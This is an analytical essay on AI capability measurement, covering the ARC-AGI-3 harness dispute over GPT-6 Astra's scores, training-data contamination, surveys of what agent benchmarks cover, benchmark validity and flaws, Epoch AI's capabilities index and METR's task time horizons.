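Scores fell sharply on ARC-AGI-2, a newer set of puzzles. The Decoder reported that the winners of the 2024 contest, who had scored 53.5% on the old puzzles, scored only 3% on the new ones. Sixteen months after ARC-AGI-2 launched, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, matching the previous best.

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was faster still. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for those two models. Opus 4.8 reached 1.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July 2026. Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

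Astra's run cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $20 per game. Chollet defines an intelligent system as one that uses few resources to learn something new, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves, so the price of a run doesn't affect its score.

### The dispute over Astra's 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every model the same short instruction and passes the text of each reply on to the next turn. The model can therefore leave notes for itself, but it loses any reasoning it didn't write down. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the hidden reasoning between turns and condenses the history when it gets long. Playing with the Standard harness is a bit like playing chess by post with no memory of the game except your own notes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results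 for different levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

More thinking made the Standard runs cheaper, because Astra needed fewer moves. With the adapter, the amount of thinking hardly mattered, and Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none" (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*).

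The argument about harnesses began before Astra. In July, OpenAI wrote in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored so badly after solving long-standing open problems in mathematics. When OpenAI kept the model's reasoning between moves and condensed old context, Sol scored 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this with the official scores of 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5.

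However, the 38.3% probably came from the public games, which are easier. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives Sol's ordinary score on those games as 13.3%. The 38.3% is about three times that, which matches the claim in OpenAI's title, but nearly five times 7.8%. If it did come from the public games, OpenAI's figure doesn't show that Sol beat Opus 5.

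Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point about the settings. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but said general settings were fair if every customer could use them and their developers hadn't designed them for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that allowing them could make comparisons between companies uneven, but thought this was acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and costs.

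Which score to use depends on the comparison. On the Standard harness, the score rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, a very large improvement. Many reports instead compare Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, but the models used different harnesses for those two scores. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The title of Constantin's article goes too far in crediting the harness instead of the model, since Sol had similar help and scored only 38.3%, probably on easier games.

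Choosing the best run also makes a small difference to the score. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra's score was 98.6% in a draft sent to journalists before the launch and 99.9% in the version OpenAI published. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, attributed the changing figures in OpenAI's announcement to companies rerunning tests in search of the best result. Here, the two numbers match the maximum-effort and high-effort runs in ARC Prize's table, so OpenAI may just have switched to the better one.

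### When a hand-built harness does the work

A harness can also contain strategies that people have worked out. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. On a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

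ARC Prize concluded from the 97.1% score that the model could read the screen and enter moves, so the format wasn't causing its failures. It also concluded from the second 0% score that engineered harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games, so it excludes them from its official scores.

The evidence for the first conclusion is stronger. TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers had worked on, so the harness seems to have carried over to at least one new game. BP35 is also unusually hard. Only 2 of 14 people completed it, compared with 6 of 12 for TR87, and the model may have failed for the same reasons most people did.

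Zeng and colleagues later built a harness called Schema, which has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. They reported 99% on the public games with two Anthropic models, including Opus 4.8, which had an official score of 1.5% on the private games. ARC Prize hasn't verified the 99%, and it warns that public scores mean little because designers can study those games. To show this, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

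Still, the result suggests that some of what the models lacked was a good procedure. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) had already identified loops that repeatedly refine a program as the main theme of that year's contest. In September, ARC Prize observed Astra turning unfamiliar games into logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to keep track of them. This resembles a prediction in the March paper that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up inside the models, just as step-by-step prompting had become part of OpenAI's o1.

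A score below 1% in March 2026 could rise quickly, because many of the failures came from how the model was working, which developers could change without a new kind of AI.

### Signs that models had absorbed ARC data

ARC Prize believes that leading models had absorbed a lot of material from its first two tests. Its best example comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the puzzles as grids of digits, and in ARC's files 3 stands for green and 6 for magenta. The instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code, but the model referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. It had evidently seen a lot of ARC data, though this doesn't show that it knew the answers to the private puzzles.

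But a developer wouldn't need those answers. It could have a model invent new puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the solutions automatically, then train on the reasoning that worked. With millions of such puzzles, almost everything in the private set would be familiar. ARC-AGI-2 made this easier because its public and private sets were matched in difficulty, so that scores on one would predict scores on the other.

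According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*, OpenAI said that the training data for the o3 version tested in December 2024 included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. People take the test without comparable practice.

ARC-AGI-3's private games differ from its public ones, partly to limit the benefit of training on the public games. That may not be enough, because Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format had become public and could have trained it on similar games. Guanghan Ning, who runs a private benchmark of puzzle games called Witness, found that Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on another game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

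Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that a single game could be an isolated setback, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning agreed that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole, though far less than on ARC-AGI-3. Most likely, the model improved at unfamiliar games in general, and improved more at games like those in ARC-AGI-3. Astra came out even later, so the same doubt applies to its score.

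### Did the series detect reasoning models?

The ARC-AGI-3 paper claims that ARC-AGI-1 was, at the time, the only benchmark to show exactly when leading AI systems began to reason about new problems. The scores support part of this claim. For four years, larger language models barely improved the score, and then o3, which could spend time reasoning, raised it sharply. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) told readers they would need to update their intuitions about AI, and the success of coding agents over the following year suggests this was right.

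The word "only" is harder to accept, because ARC Prize's own scores aren't evidence of what other tests missed. The jump also didn't come from reasoning models alone. Contest entries that adapted to each puzzle while solving it had already passed 50%, and Data Phoenix mentions efficient solutions reaching 81%, some by brute force. Training on ARC puzzles probably helped o3 too.

Low scores were also a poor guide to usefulness. Language models became valuable to many people while their ARC-AGI-1 results barely changed, and GPT-5.6 Sol was solving open mathematical problems when it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

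### The argument over AGI

Brockman, OpenAI's president, said only that Astra might come to mark the arrival of AGI. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived", as Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* reports. Kamradt called Astra the best model ARC Prize had ever tested, but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". He pointed out that ARC Prize had said when it launched the benchmark that saturating it would not prove AGI.

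This could look like moving the goalposts. When ARC Prize released its human data, it wrote "We do not yet have AGI" and called the dataset "the receipt". Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* presented the benchmark as a warning of AGI, and quoted Chollet as saying that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI.

The statements are consistent, however. Failing at simple unfamiliar games would count against a claim of AGI, but succeeding at them wouldn't establish it, just as a triathlete has to be able to swim but not every good swimmer is a triathlete. The failure would also have to come from a fair test. Sol's 7.8% was weaker evidence against AGI than it appeared to be, because the score depended partly on a harness that threw away the model's reasoning.

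Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of AGI. ARC Prize defines it as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Even a perfect score on 135 games would cover very little of that range. OpenAI's charter refers to most economically valuable work, which puzzle games test indirectly at best. According to Live Science, Astra ranked well below its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's set of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, describes today's AI as "jagged AGI". That fits Astra's results, but abilities this uneven are "general" only in a very loose sense.

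### What a closed gap shows

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% on both of the first two ARC tests but 7.8% on the third, so the high scores did not prove that AI could learn new things as people do. The low score did not prove that there was a lasting barrier either, since Astra scored 62.7% on the third test with the same harness less than two months later.

More resets are likely, as TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), a summary of an interview with Knoop, reports plans for yearly releases up to a fifth version. Scores on each new version will probably start near zero by design, as they did on Humanity's Last Exam, so the duration of a gap between people and AI is more informative than its size at launch. The gaps have been closing faster, but developers have also had more reason to close them as the tests became famous.

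When AI closes a gap with people on one of these tests, the result refutes a specific claim about what AI can't do. It's no longer reasonable to say that AI systems can't work out the rules and goal of a small unfamiliar game without instructions, because Astra did this in most of ARC-AGI-3's private games, even with the less favourable harness. It's less certain whether Astra could do the same in a setting that nobody had trained it for, and a score on a famous test can't settle that.

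The games also leave out much of what makes unfamiliar situations difficult for people. The game waits while the player thinks, a level lasts minutes rather than months, and players can restart a level after a mistake. Someone starting a new job has to learn the unwritten rules while other people are changing them, and some of their mistakes can't be undone.

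## Surveys and audits of existing benchmarks

ARC-AGI uses one kind of task to test one kind of ability. Some researchers treat benchmarks as data to find out what they measure as a group. They have matched benchmark tasks to real jobs, looked for definitions in hundreds of published tests, and checked whether models that do well on one test also do well on others.

### The work that benchmarks cover

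*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) compares 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks, with the jobs people do in the United States. It uses O\*NET, a US government database that breaks occupations down into tasks. For example, one of an accountant's tasks is preparing adjusting journal entries. O\*NET also groups occupations into job families, 23 of which the study used, and describes 41 general work activities that occur in many jobs, such as getting information.

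Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5 the text of each benchmark task and the lists of jobs and activities, and asked it to pick all that applied. To save money, they used a sample of 10,288 tasks. They kept drawing tasks from each large benchmark until new ones added little coverage. They then compared the results with government figures on employment and pay.

Most of the effort goes into computing and mathematics, a job family that accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Several other families do most of their work on computers but hardly appear in the benchmarks:

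| Job family | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The shares in the last column are out of 19,179 examples, nearly twice the number of sampled tasks. Most tasks belong to more than one job family, so each task probably appears in the total once for each of its families. If so, the 1.4% includes tasks that involve only a little management.

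Benchmarks are just as lopsided in the activities they cover, concentrating on getting information and working with computers. Weighted by how much each activity matters in each job, these make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment. (Wang and colleagues put the combined share at under 5%, but their figures add up to 5.5%.) Benchmarks barely cover dealing with other people, which is part of nearly every job.

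The findings depend on GPT-5 having sorted the tasks correctly. In the main text, two people reviewed 90 examples, with agreement of 90.9% on jobs and 89.3% on activities. In an appendix, three graduate students reviewed 20 examples from each benchmark, with agreement of 92% and 93%. It's unclear how the two accounts fit together, but errors of around 10% couldn't produce an imbalance this large. Many of the disagreements were reasonable, since a task like "Build a music recommendation system" could count as media work or as programming.

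Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance mostly to convenience. A test maker can describe a programming task in a paragraph and score the answer by running the code. If the task were to reorganise a struggling sales team, people would disagree about the goal, the results might take a year to appear, and no program could mark them. They didn't test this explanation against others, such as the fact that the people who build benchmarks are often programmers. They acknowledge that programming skill can help with many other kinds of work, so the emphasis on it isn't simply a mistake.

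Benchmarks also cover only parts of the work in many fields. Wang and colleagues estimated the complexity of tasks by counting the distinct steps in agents' recorded attempts. Navigating the menus of a travel site has a complexity of 2, while filling in and checking a tax-credit form has a complexity of 12. Outside computing, business and office work, most tasks had a complexity of 6 or less. A good score in those fields may therefore reflect only the simplest parts of the job.

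### A second map, from a company that sells expertise

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* applies the same method to 29 benchmarks. It counts an O\*NET task as covered only if at least five benchmark prompts correspond to it. By that standard, the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks. Only 208 of 923 occupations have any covered task.

This looks much worse than the coverage Wang and colleagues reported, which was 56.5% for jobs and 85.4% for activities. But those percentages equal 13 of the 23 job families and 35 of the 41 activities, so a whole job family apparently counts as covered when any sampled task falls into it. The unit also makes a large difference in Mercor's own data, where the benchmarks reach 16 of the 22 job families (73%), 23% of occupations and 5% of tasks. A coverage figure is therefore unclear unless its unit is given.

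Law shows the same problem. Wang and colleagues found that only 0.3% of examples involved legal work, while Mercor counts 5 of 7 legal occupations as covered. Both figures can be right, because a modest number of prompts is enough to cover a few occupations. Mercor also limited the number of benchmarks per job family so that programming wouldn't dominate. Even so, its benchmarks cover lawyers' tasks heavily and those of legal secretaries and court clerks very little, though their work is similarly exposed to AI.

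Mercor concludes that 90% of American working hours go to tasks with little or no benchmark coverage. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it offers to fill such gaps, by supplying experts to AI developers and running its own APEX benchmarks. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor's clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic.

Mercor acknowledges the main weaknesses of its estimate. Its list of benchmarks is incomplete, which makes coverage look lower than it is. It also left out saturated benchmarks, which probably hides some coverage of tasks that are easy for AI. The working hours are another group's estimates, made with a language model. The 90% figure is therefore best treated as provisional, though even a large correction would leave most working hours uncovered.

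The two maps also come with different explanations for the gaps. Mercor found that benchmarks were more likely to cover tasks in occupations with a larger total wage bill, and infers that AI researchers are starting with the largest labour markets. Wang and colleagues think convenience has more influence than economic value. But Mercor deliberately chose benchmarks with economically valuable tasks, which weakens its evidence.

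Both maps can miss most or all of a test whose tasks are private. Wang and colleagues list nine tasks for the Remote Labor Index, a test made from freelance projects. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects, only 10 of them public, so the map probably missed nearly all of the test. Mercor generally requires at least 25 public tasks, which would exclude the index altogether.

O\*NET itself is incomplete. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* describes a working paper in which Stanford Digital Economy Lab researchers found the missing tasks in just six occupations. If a task isn't in the database, neither map can show that benchmarks fail to cover it.

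Despite these problems, it's safe to conclude that an average score across popular agent benchmarks mostly measures programming and computer use. A forecaster who treats it as an average across the economy will be wrong by an unknown amount and in an unknown direction, because AI might be better or worse at the work nobody has tested.

### Whether test makers define what they measure

A task drawn from the right job can still measure the wrong thing. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) systematically reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity. More than half used a contested definition of what they were supposed to measure, or no definition at all, according to *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026). *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports from the same review that only 53.4% presented any evidence that they measured what they were supposed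 to.

Branford and Kraft use mathematical ability to show why definitions matter. A software engineer may want to know whether a model will get the right answers in a particular product, while a cognitive scientist may want to know whether it does mathematics the way people do. One test is unlikely to serve both well. Branford and Kraft favour a procedure proposed by Wallach and colleagues, in which test makers choose one definition for a stated purpose, design the test to fit it, and then check that the scores reflect it.

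They also argue that the lack of evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless, misleading". That goes too far, because a test may still be valid even if its maker offers no evidence of validity. The need for evidence also depends on the claim. Reporting only that a model fixed 60 of 100 software bugs requires little supporting theory, but claiming that the same result measures "reasoning" requires much more.

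Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in the review came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. Without these, a leaderboard may rank one model above another based on a score difference no larger than the random variation on GPQA Diamond.

An average score can also hide gaps in what a test covers. Branford and Kraft cite an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which had too many questions about men and Western places. Suppose 90 of 100 questions concern Western countries, and a model gets 95% of those right but only 40% of the rest. Its overall score is 89.5%, and a reader in Nairobi could not tell from that score how poorly the model does on questions about Kenya.

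### Flaws that raise scores and flaws that lower them

Individual tasks can also be faulty, which can make AI look better or worse depending on the fault. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that errors in a benchmark limit the highest score any model can reach. For instance, the automatic checks in a programming test might fail a correct program because it lacks a detail that the instructions never mentioned.

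Other flaws push scores up. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses at random will get about 25%. A model may also have seen the test questions in training, or developers may have trained it on examples that closely resemble them. Branford and Kraft say people suspect the latter has happened with SWE-bench. They also quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who said the company had "fudged" the results for its Llama 4 models "a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks.

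The size of the effect depends on how good the model is. Suppose 10% of a test's tasks are impossible to pass. Or suppose instead that the tasks are sound, but the model has seen the answers to 10% of them:

| Score on a flawless test | Score if 10% of tasks are impossible | Score if 10% of answers have leaked |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 55% |
| 90% | 81% | 91% |

Impossible tasks lower scores more for strong models than for weak ones, because strong models would have passed most of those tasks if they had been solvable. Leaked answers raise scores more for weak models, which would otherwise have failed. A new benchmark with leaked answers may therefore make AI look more capable than it is, while an old one with impossible tasks may make progress seem to stall when models are still improving.

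The flaws can also cancel out. Suppose 10% of the tasks are impossible and the answers to a different 10% have leaked. A model that would solve 50% of sound tasks still scores 50%, while one that would solve 90% scores 82%. A plausible score therefore doesn't prove that the tasks are sound, but a score above the ceiling set by the impossible tasks is a warning sign. When a model passes a check that nobody could have satisfied from the instructions alone, it has probably seen the answer.

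The secrecy around OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath was a good reason for distrust, but it doesn't prove that the problems leaked. Branford and Kraft treat the funding as a scandal because OpenAI and Epoch AI kept it secret until the release of OpenAI's o3 and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems. Epoch AI's later check of GPT-5.4 Pro found no sign of an advantage, though that doesn't settle what happened with o3.

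### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

Benchmarks also saturate quickly. Zhu cites a study by Akhtar and colleagues (2026), which found that nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated and that older ones were more likely to be saturated. This makes it hard to compare models released several years apart, because new models get nearly everything right on the old tests, while the new tests are so hard that old models score zero.

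Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, developed a way round this, which Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method gives each model one number for its capability and each benchmark one number for its difficulty, both on the same scale. It predicts scores with this formula:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope is steeper when the tasks within a benchmark are closer in difficulty, because a small gain in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

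For example, Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 4, the formula predicts scores of about 12% for GPT-4 and 90% for GPT-5.

Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities and difficulties together, using a computer to adjust them until the predicted scores were as close as possible to 1,324 real scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared without having taken the same test, as long as other models connect their tests. Chess ratings similarly compare players who have never met through the opponents they share. The zero point is arbitrary, and Ho and colleagues set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older and easier benchmark. The published index uses a different scale for readability.

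By this measure, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly half the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The pace nearly doubled around April 2024. However, when Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations that other evidence can confirm.

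The index also tends to exaggerate the difficulty of new benchmarks. If nearly every model scores close to zero, the formula can't separate a test that is slightly out of reach from one that is far beyond it. In 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that the hardest benchmarks were well beyond the best models of the time, and warned that this was probably an overestimate. Models had saturated one of these benchmarks, FrontierMath Tier 4, by September 2026.

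An index's scores also depend on which benchmarks it includes. Publishing the two halves of a benchmark under different names would roughly double its weight, even though the questions were the same. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. An index built from existing benchmarks can't correct for the work those benchmarks leave out.

Ho and colleagues know that a single number can't fully describe a model. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Still, the formula predicted scores fairly well on benchmarks that many models had taken.

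The index also did better than most single tests at predicting a separate measure, the length of task that a model can finish half the time. It accounted for 85% of the variation between models, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average for every model. These comparisons often involve only a dozen or so models, so the exact percentages mean little, but they suggest that a broad set of tests is a safer guide than any single one.

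### One ability or several

Some benchmarks imitate paid work, and organisations use them to decide which models to buy. Zhu asked whether these benchmarks measure anything that general benchmarks miss.

Zhu used scores that Artificial Analysis had published by 6 July 2026. The main analysis covers 96 model configurations with results on all 12 of his benchmarks, counting the same model at two reasoning settings as two configurations. Four of the benchmarks are economic. GDPval uses professional assignments, Terminal-Bench has models work on a computer's command line, and two τ-Bench tests involve multi-step tasks with software tools. The other eight cover areas such as academic knowledge, scientific programming and following instructions. Zhu fixed his hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis.

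Scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. Zhu used factor analysis to look for groups of tests whose scores move together more closely than the overall pattern would explain. Psychologists use the same method to test whether verbal and numerical ability are separate. If economic benchmarks measured a separate ability, they should form such a group.

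Zhu did not find a separate factor for economic benchmarks. He kept a factor only if it was stronger than the factors that random data of the same size would produce, and only one general factor met that standard. When he forced the method to produce three factors, the economic benchmarks clustered together, but he treats this as a hypothesis for later studies. Other researchers have found one, three or eight factors in language-model scores, partly because they used different rules for when to stop adding factors.

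His other test gave a different answer. He hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the remaining eleven. Predictions using only each model's average score accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and predictions using three factors accounted for 81%. The improvement was small but unlikely to be due to chance.

There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. The three factors predicted better than the average with the simple linear methods that fitted the data best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. They also improved predictions for the non-economic benchmarks, by slightly more if anything, so the extra information isn't specifically about economic work. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, he kept the other three economic benchmarks among the predictors, and he didn't test whether academic scores alone could predict all four.

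The two tests can disagree because one needs a stronger signal than the other. A separate economic factor would appear only if the economic benchmarks shared a strong pattern of their own, which is hard to detect with 96 configurations. A better prediction needs only a little extra information. The benchmarks most likely measure one large general tendency and some smaller differences that a single average misses.

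### Using one test as a proxy for others

Much of the general tendency is that newer models are better at nearly everything. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. A strong correlation between two tests can therefore be less useful for comparing models released around the same time. Similarly, shoe size predicts reading ability quite well among children aged 5 to 15, because both increase with age, but it's almost useless within a single school class.

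Similarly, a mathematics score may reliably show that a 2026 model will do better than a 2024 model at office work, but it's a much weaker guide for a company choosing between two models released in the same month. Zhu recommends comparing models from the same period and reporting the benchmarks separately.

These correlations also measure only how models compare with each other, not how close they are to people. They would be exactly the same if every model scored 30 points lower on the office tests. GPT-6 Astra can lead other models on both mathematics and business workflows and still do far worse on the workflows than on the mathematics. A strong general factor is therefore compatible with a very uneven profile, including weaknesses that all models share.

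Zhu's general factor predicts scores on benchmarks that imitate some kinds of paid work. Nobody knows how well it would predict performance as a court clerk or a sales manager, because there are no tests of those jobs to check this proxy against.

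## Measuring AI by the length of task it can finish

METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take people, so that its results mean something outside the test and can be compared over many years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long skilled people take to finish tasks that the model has about a 50% chance of completing. METR has continued the measurements since, and its chart of them has become one of the best known in AI.

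### From timed tasks to a curve

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as spotting which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One that takes about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One of the longer tasks, which takes about eight hours, is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Software scores every answer.

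Researchers then timed skilled people on the tasks. These people had about five years of relevant experience on average and made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives a single slow person less weight than an ordinary average does. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long rather than two and a half. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks for which they had no usable human times.

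Each model attempted each task about eight times, with the same tools that the people had. Kwa and colleagues counted every attempt as a success or a failure, then fitted this formula to each model's results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and σ is the same S-shaped curve that Epoch AI's index uses, so the model's chance of success is 50% when t equals h. The number β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Epoch AI's index has to infer the difficulty of a test from AI scores, whereas METR bases difficulty on how long the task takes people.

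Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours, and each doubling of task length subtracts 0.6 inside the curve. The formula then gives these chances:

| Length of task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The model's chance of success is 80% on tasks of about 24 minutes, so its 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. The gap is wide because the chance of success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so the model fails some short tasks and completes some very long ones. If each doubling of task length subtracted 2 from the log-odds of success instead of 0.6, the 80% horizon would be about 74 minutes.

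Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The gap can be larger. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which is no better than that of older models.

Some of that gap may come from the formula. According to a note METR published in January 2026 on the limits of its method, a curve with only two adjustable numbers can't fit the short and long tasks separately. If a model improves only on long tasks, the fitted curve gets flatter, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even though it hasn't become worse at any task.

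The critic Gary Marcus thinks 50% is far too low. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he complains that a graph based on 50% success doesn't address reliability at all. METR agrees in its note that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating. But measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, and nearly all of those tasks would have to be free of errors.

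### What a two-hour horizon doesn't mean

The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, though people often mistake it for the time an AI system can work on its own. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people do.

A model with a two-hour horizon can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer with one recurring two-hour task may therefore find that the model nearly always completes it, or never does.

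Many short tasks do not count as one long task. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix uncovers a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

### The trend since 2019

The horizon has grown from seconds to days:

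| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

These values come from different versions of METR's tests. METR first gave GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. In January, METR (2026) introduced a revised set of tasks, which raised this to 3 hours 34 minutes. METR then corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March, and Lee (2026) gave a figure of about three hours in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The highest of these three figures for the same model is more than 50% above the lowest.

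The doubling time depends heavily on the period measured. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. METR's January revision gave 89 days for models released since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about that revision, put recent growth at roughly tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizeable share of available computing power.

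METR's new version of the chart, published in November 2026, showed no clear sign of that slowdown. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, or again almost exactly tenfold growth a year. The 207-day figure is still a fair summary of the whole period up to early 2025, but not of recent progress on these tests.

### Why the top of the scale is hard to read

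To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both tasks that the model mostly completes and tasks that it mostly fails. By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best models mostly failed.

Suppose METR had only ten tasks near the limit of a model's ability, all 16 hours long, and the same curve as in the earlier example. If the model completes five, its estimated horizon is 16 hours. The estimate rises to about 43 hours if it completes seven and falls to about 6 if it completes three, though a difference of two tasks could easily be luck.

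METR's real estimates also use shorter tasks, but the results are similar. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Opus 4.6 was clearly better than its predecessors, but nobody could tell from this result whether progress had sped up that winter.

The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR has to guess these times more often than it measures them. Paying several experts to spend a week each on one task is expensive, and some of them will fail.

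METR's January revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Marcus replied that the same tasks still left plenty of room for improvement if the standard was 80% success. He was right that the 80% horizon was still within range, at about four hours for Mythos Preview, though it depends on the same two-number curve.

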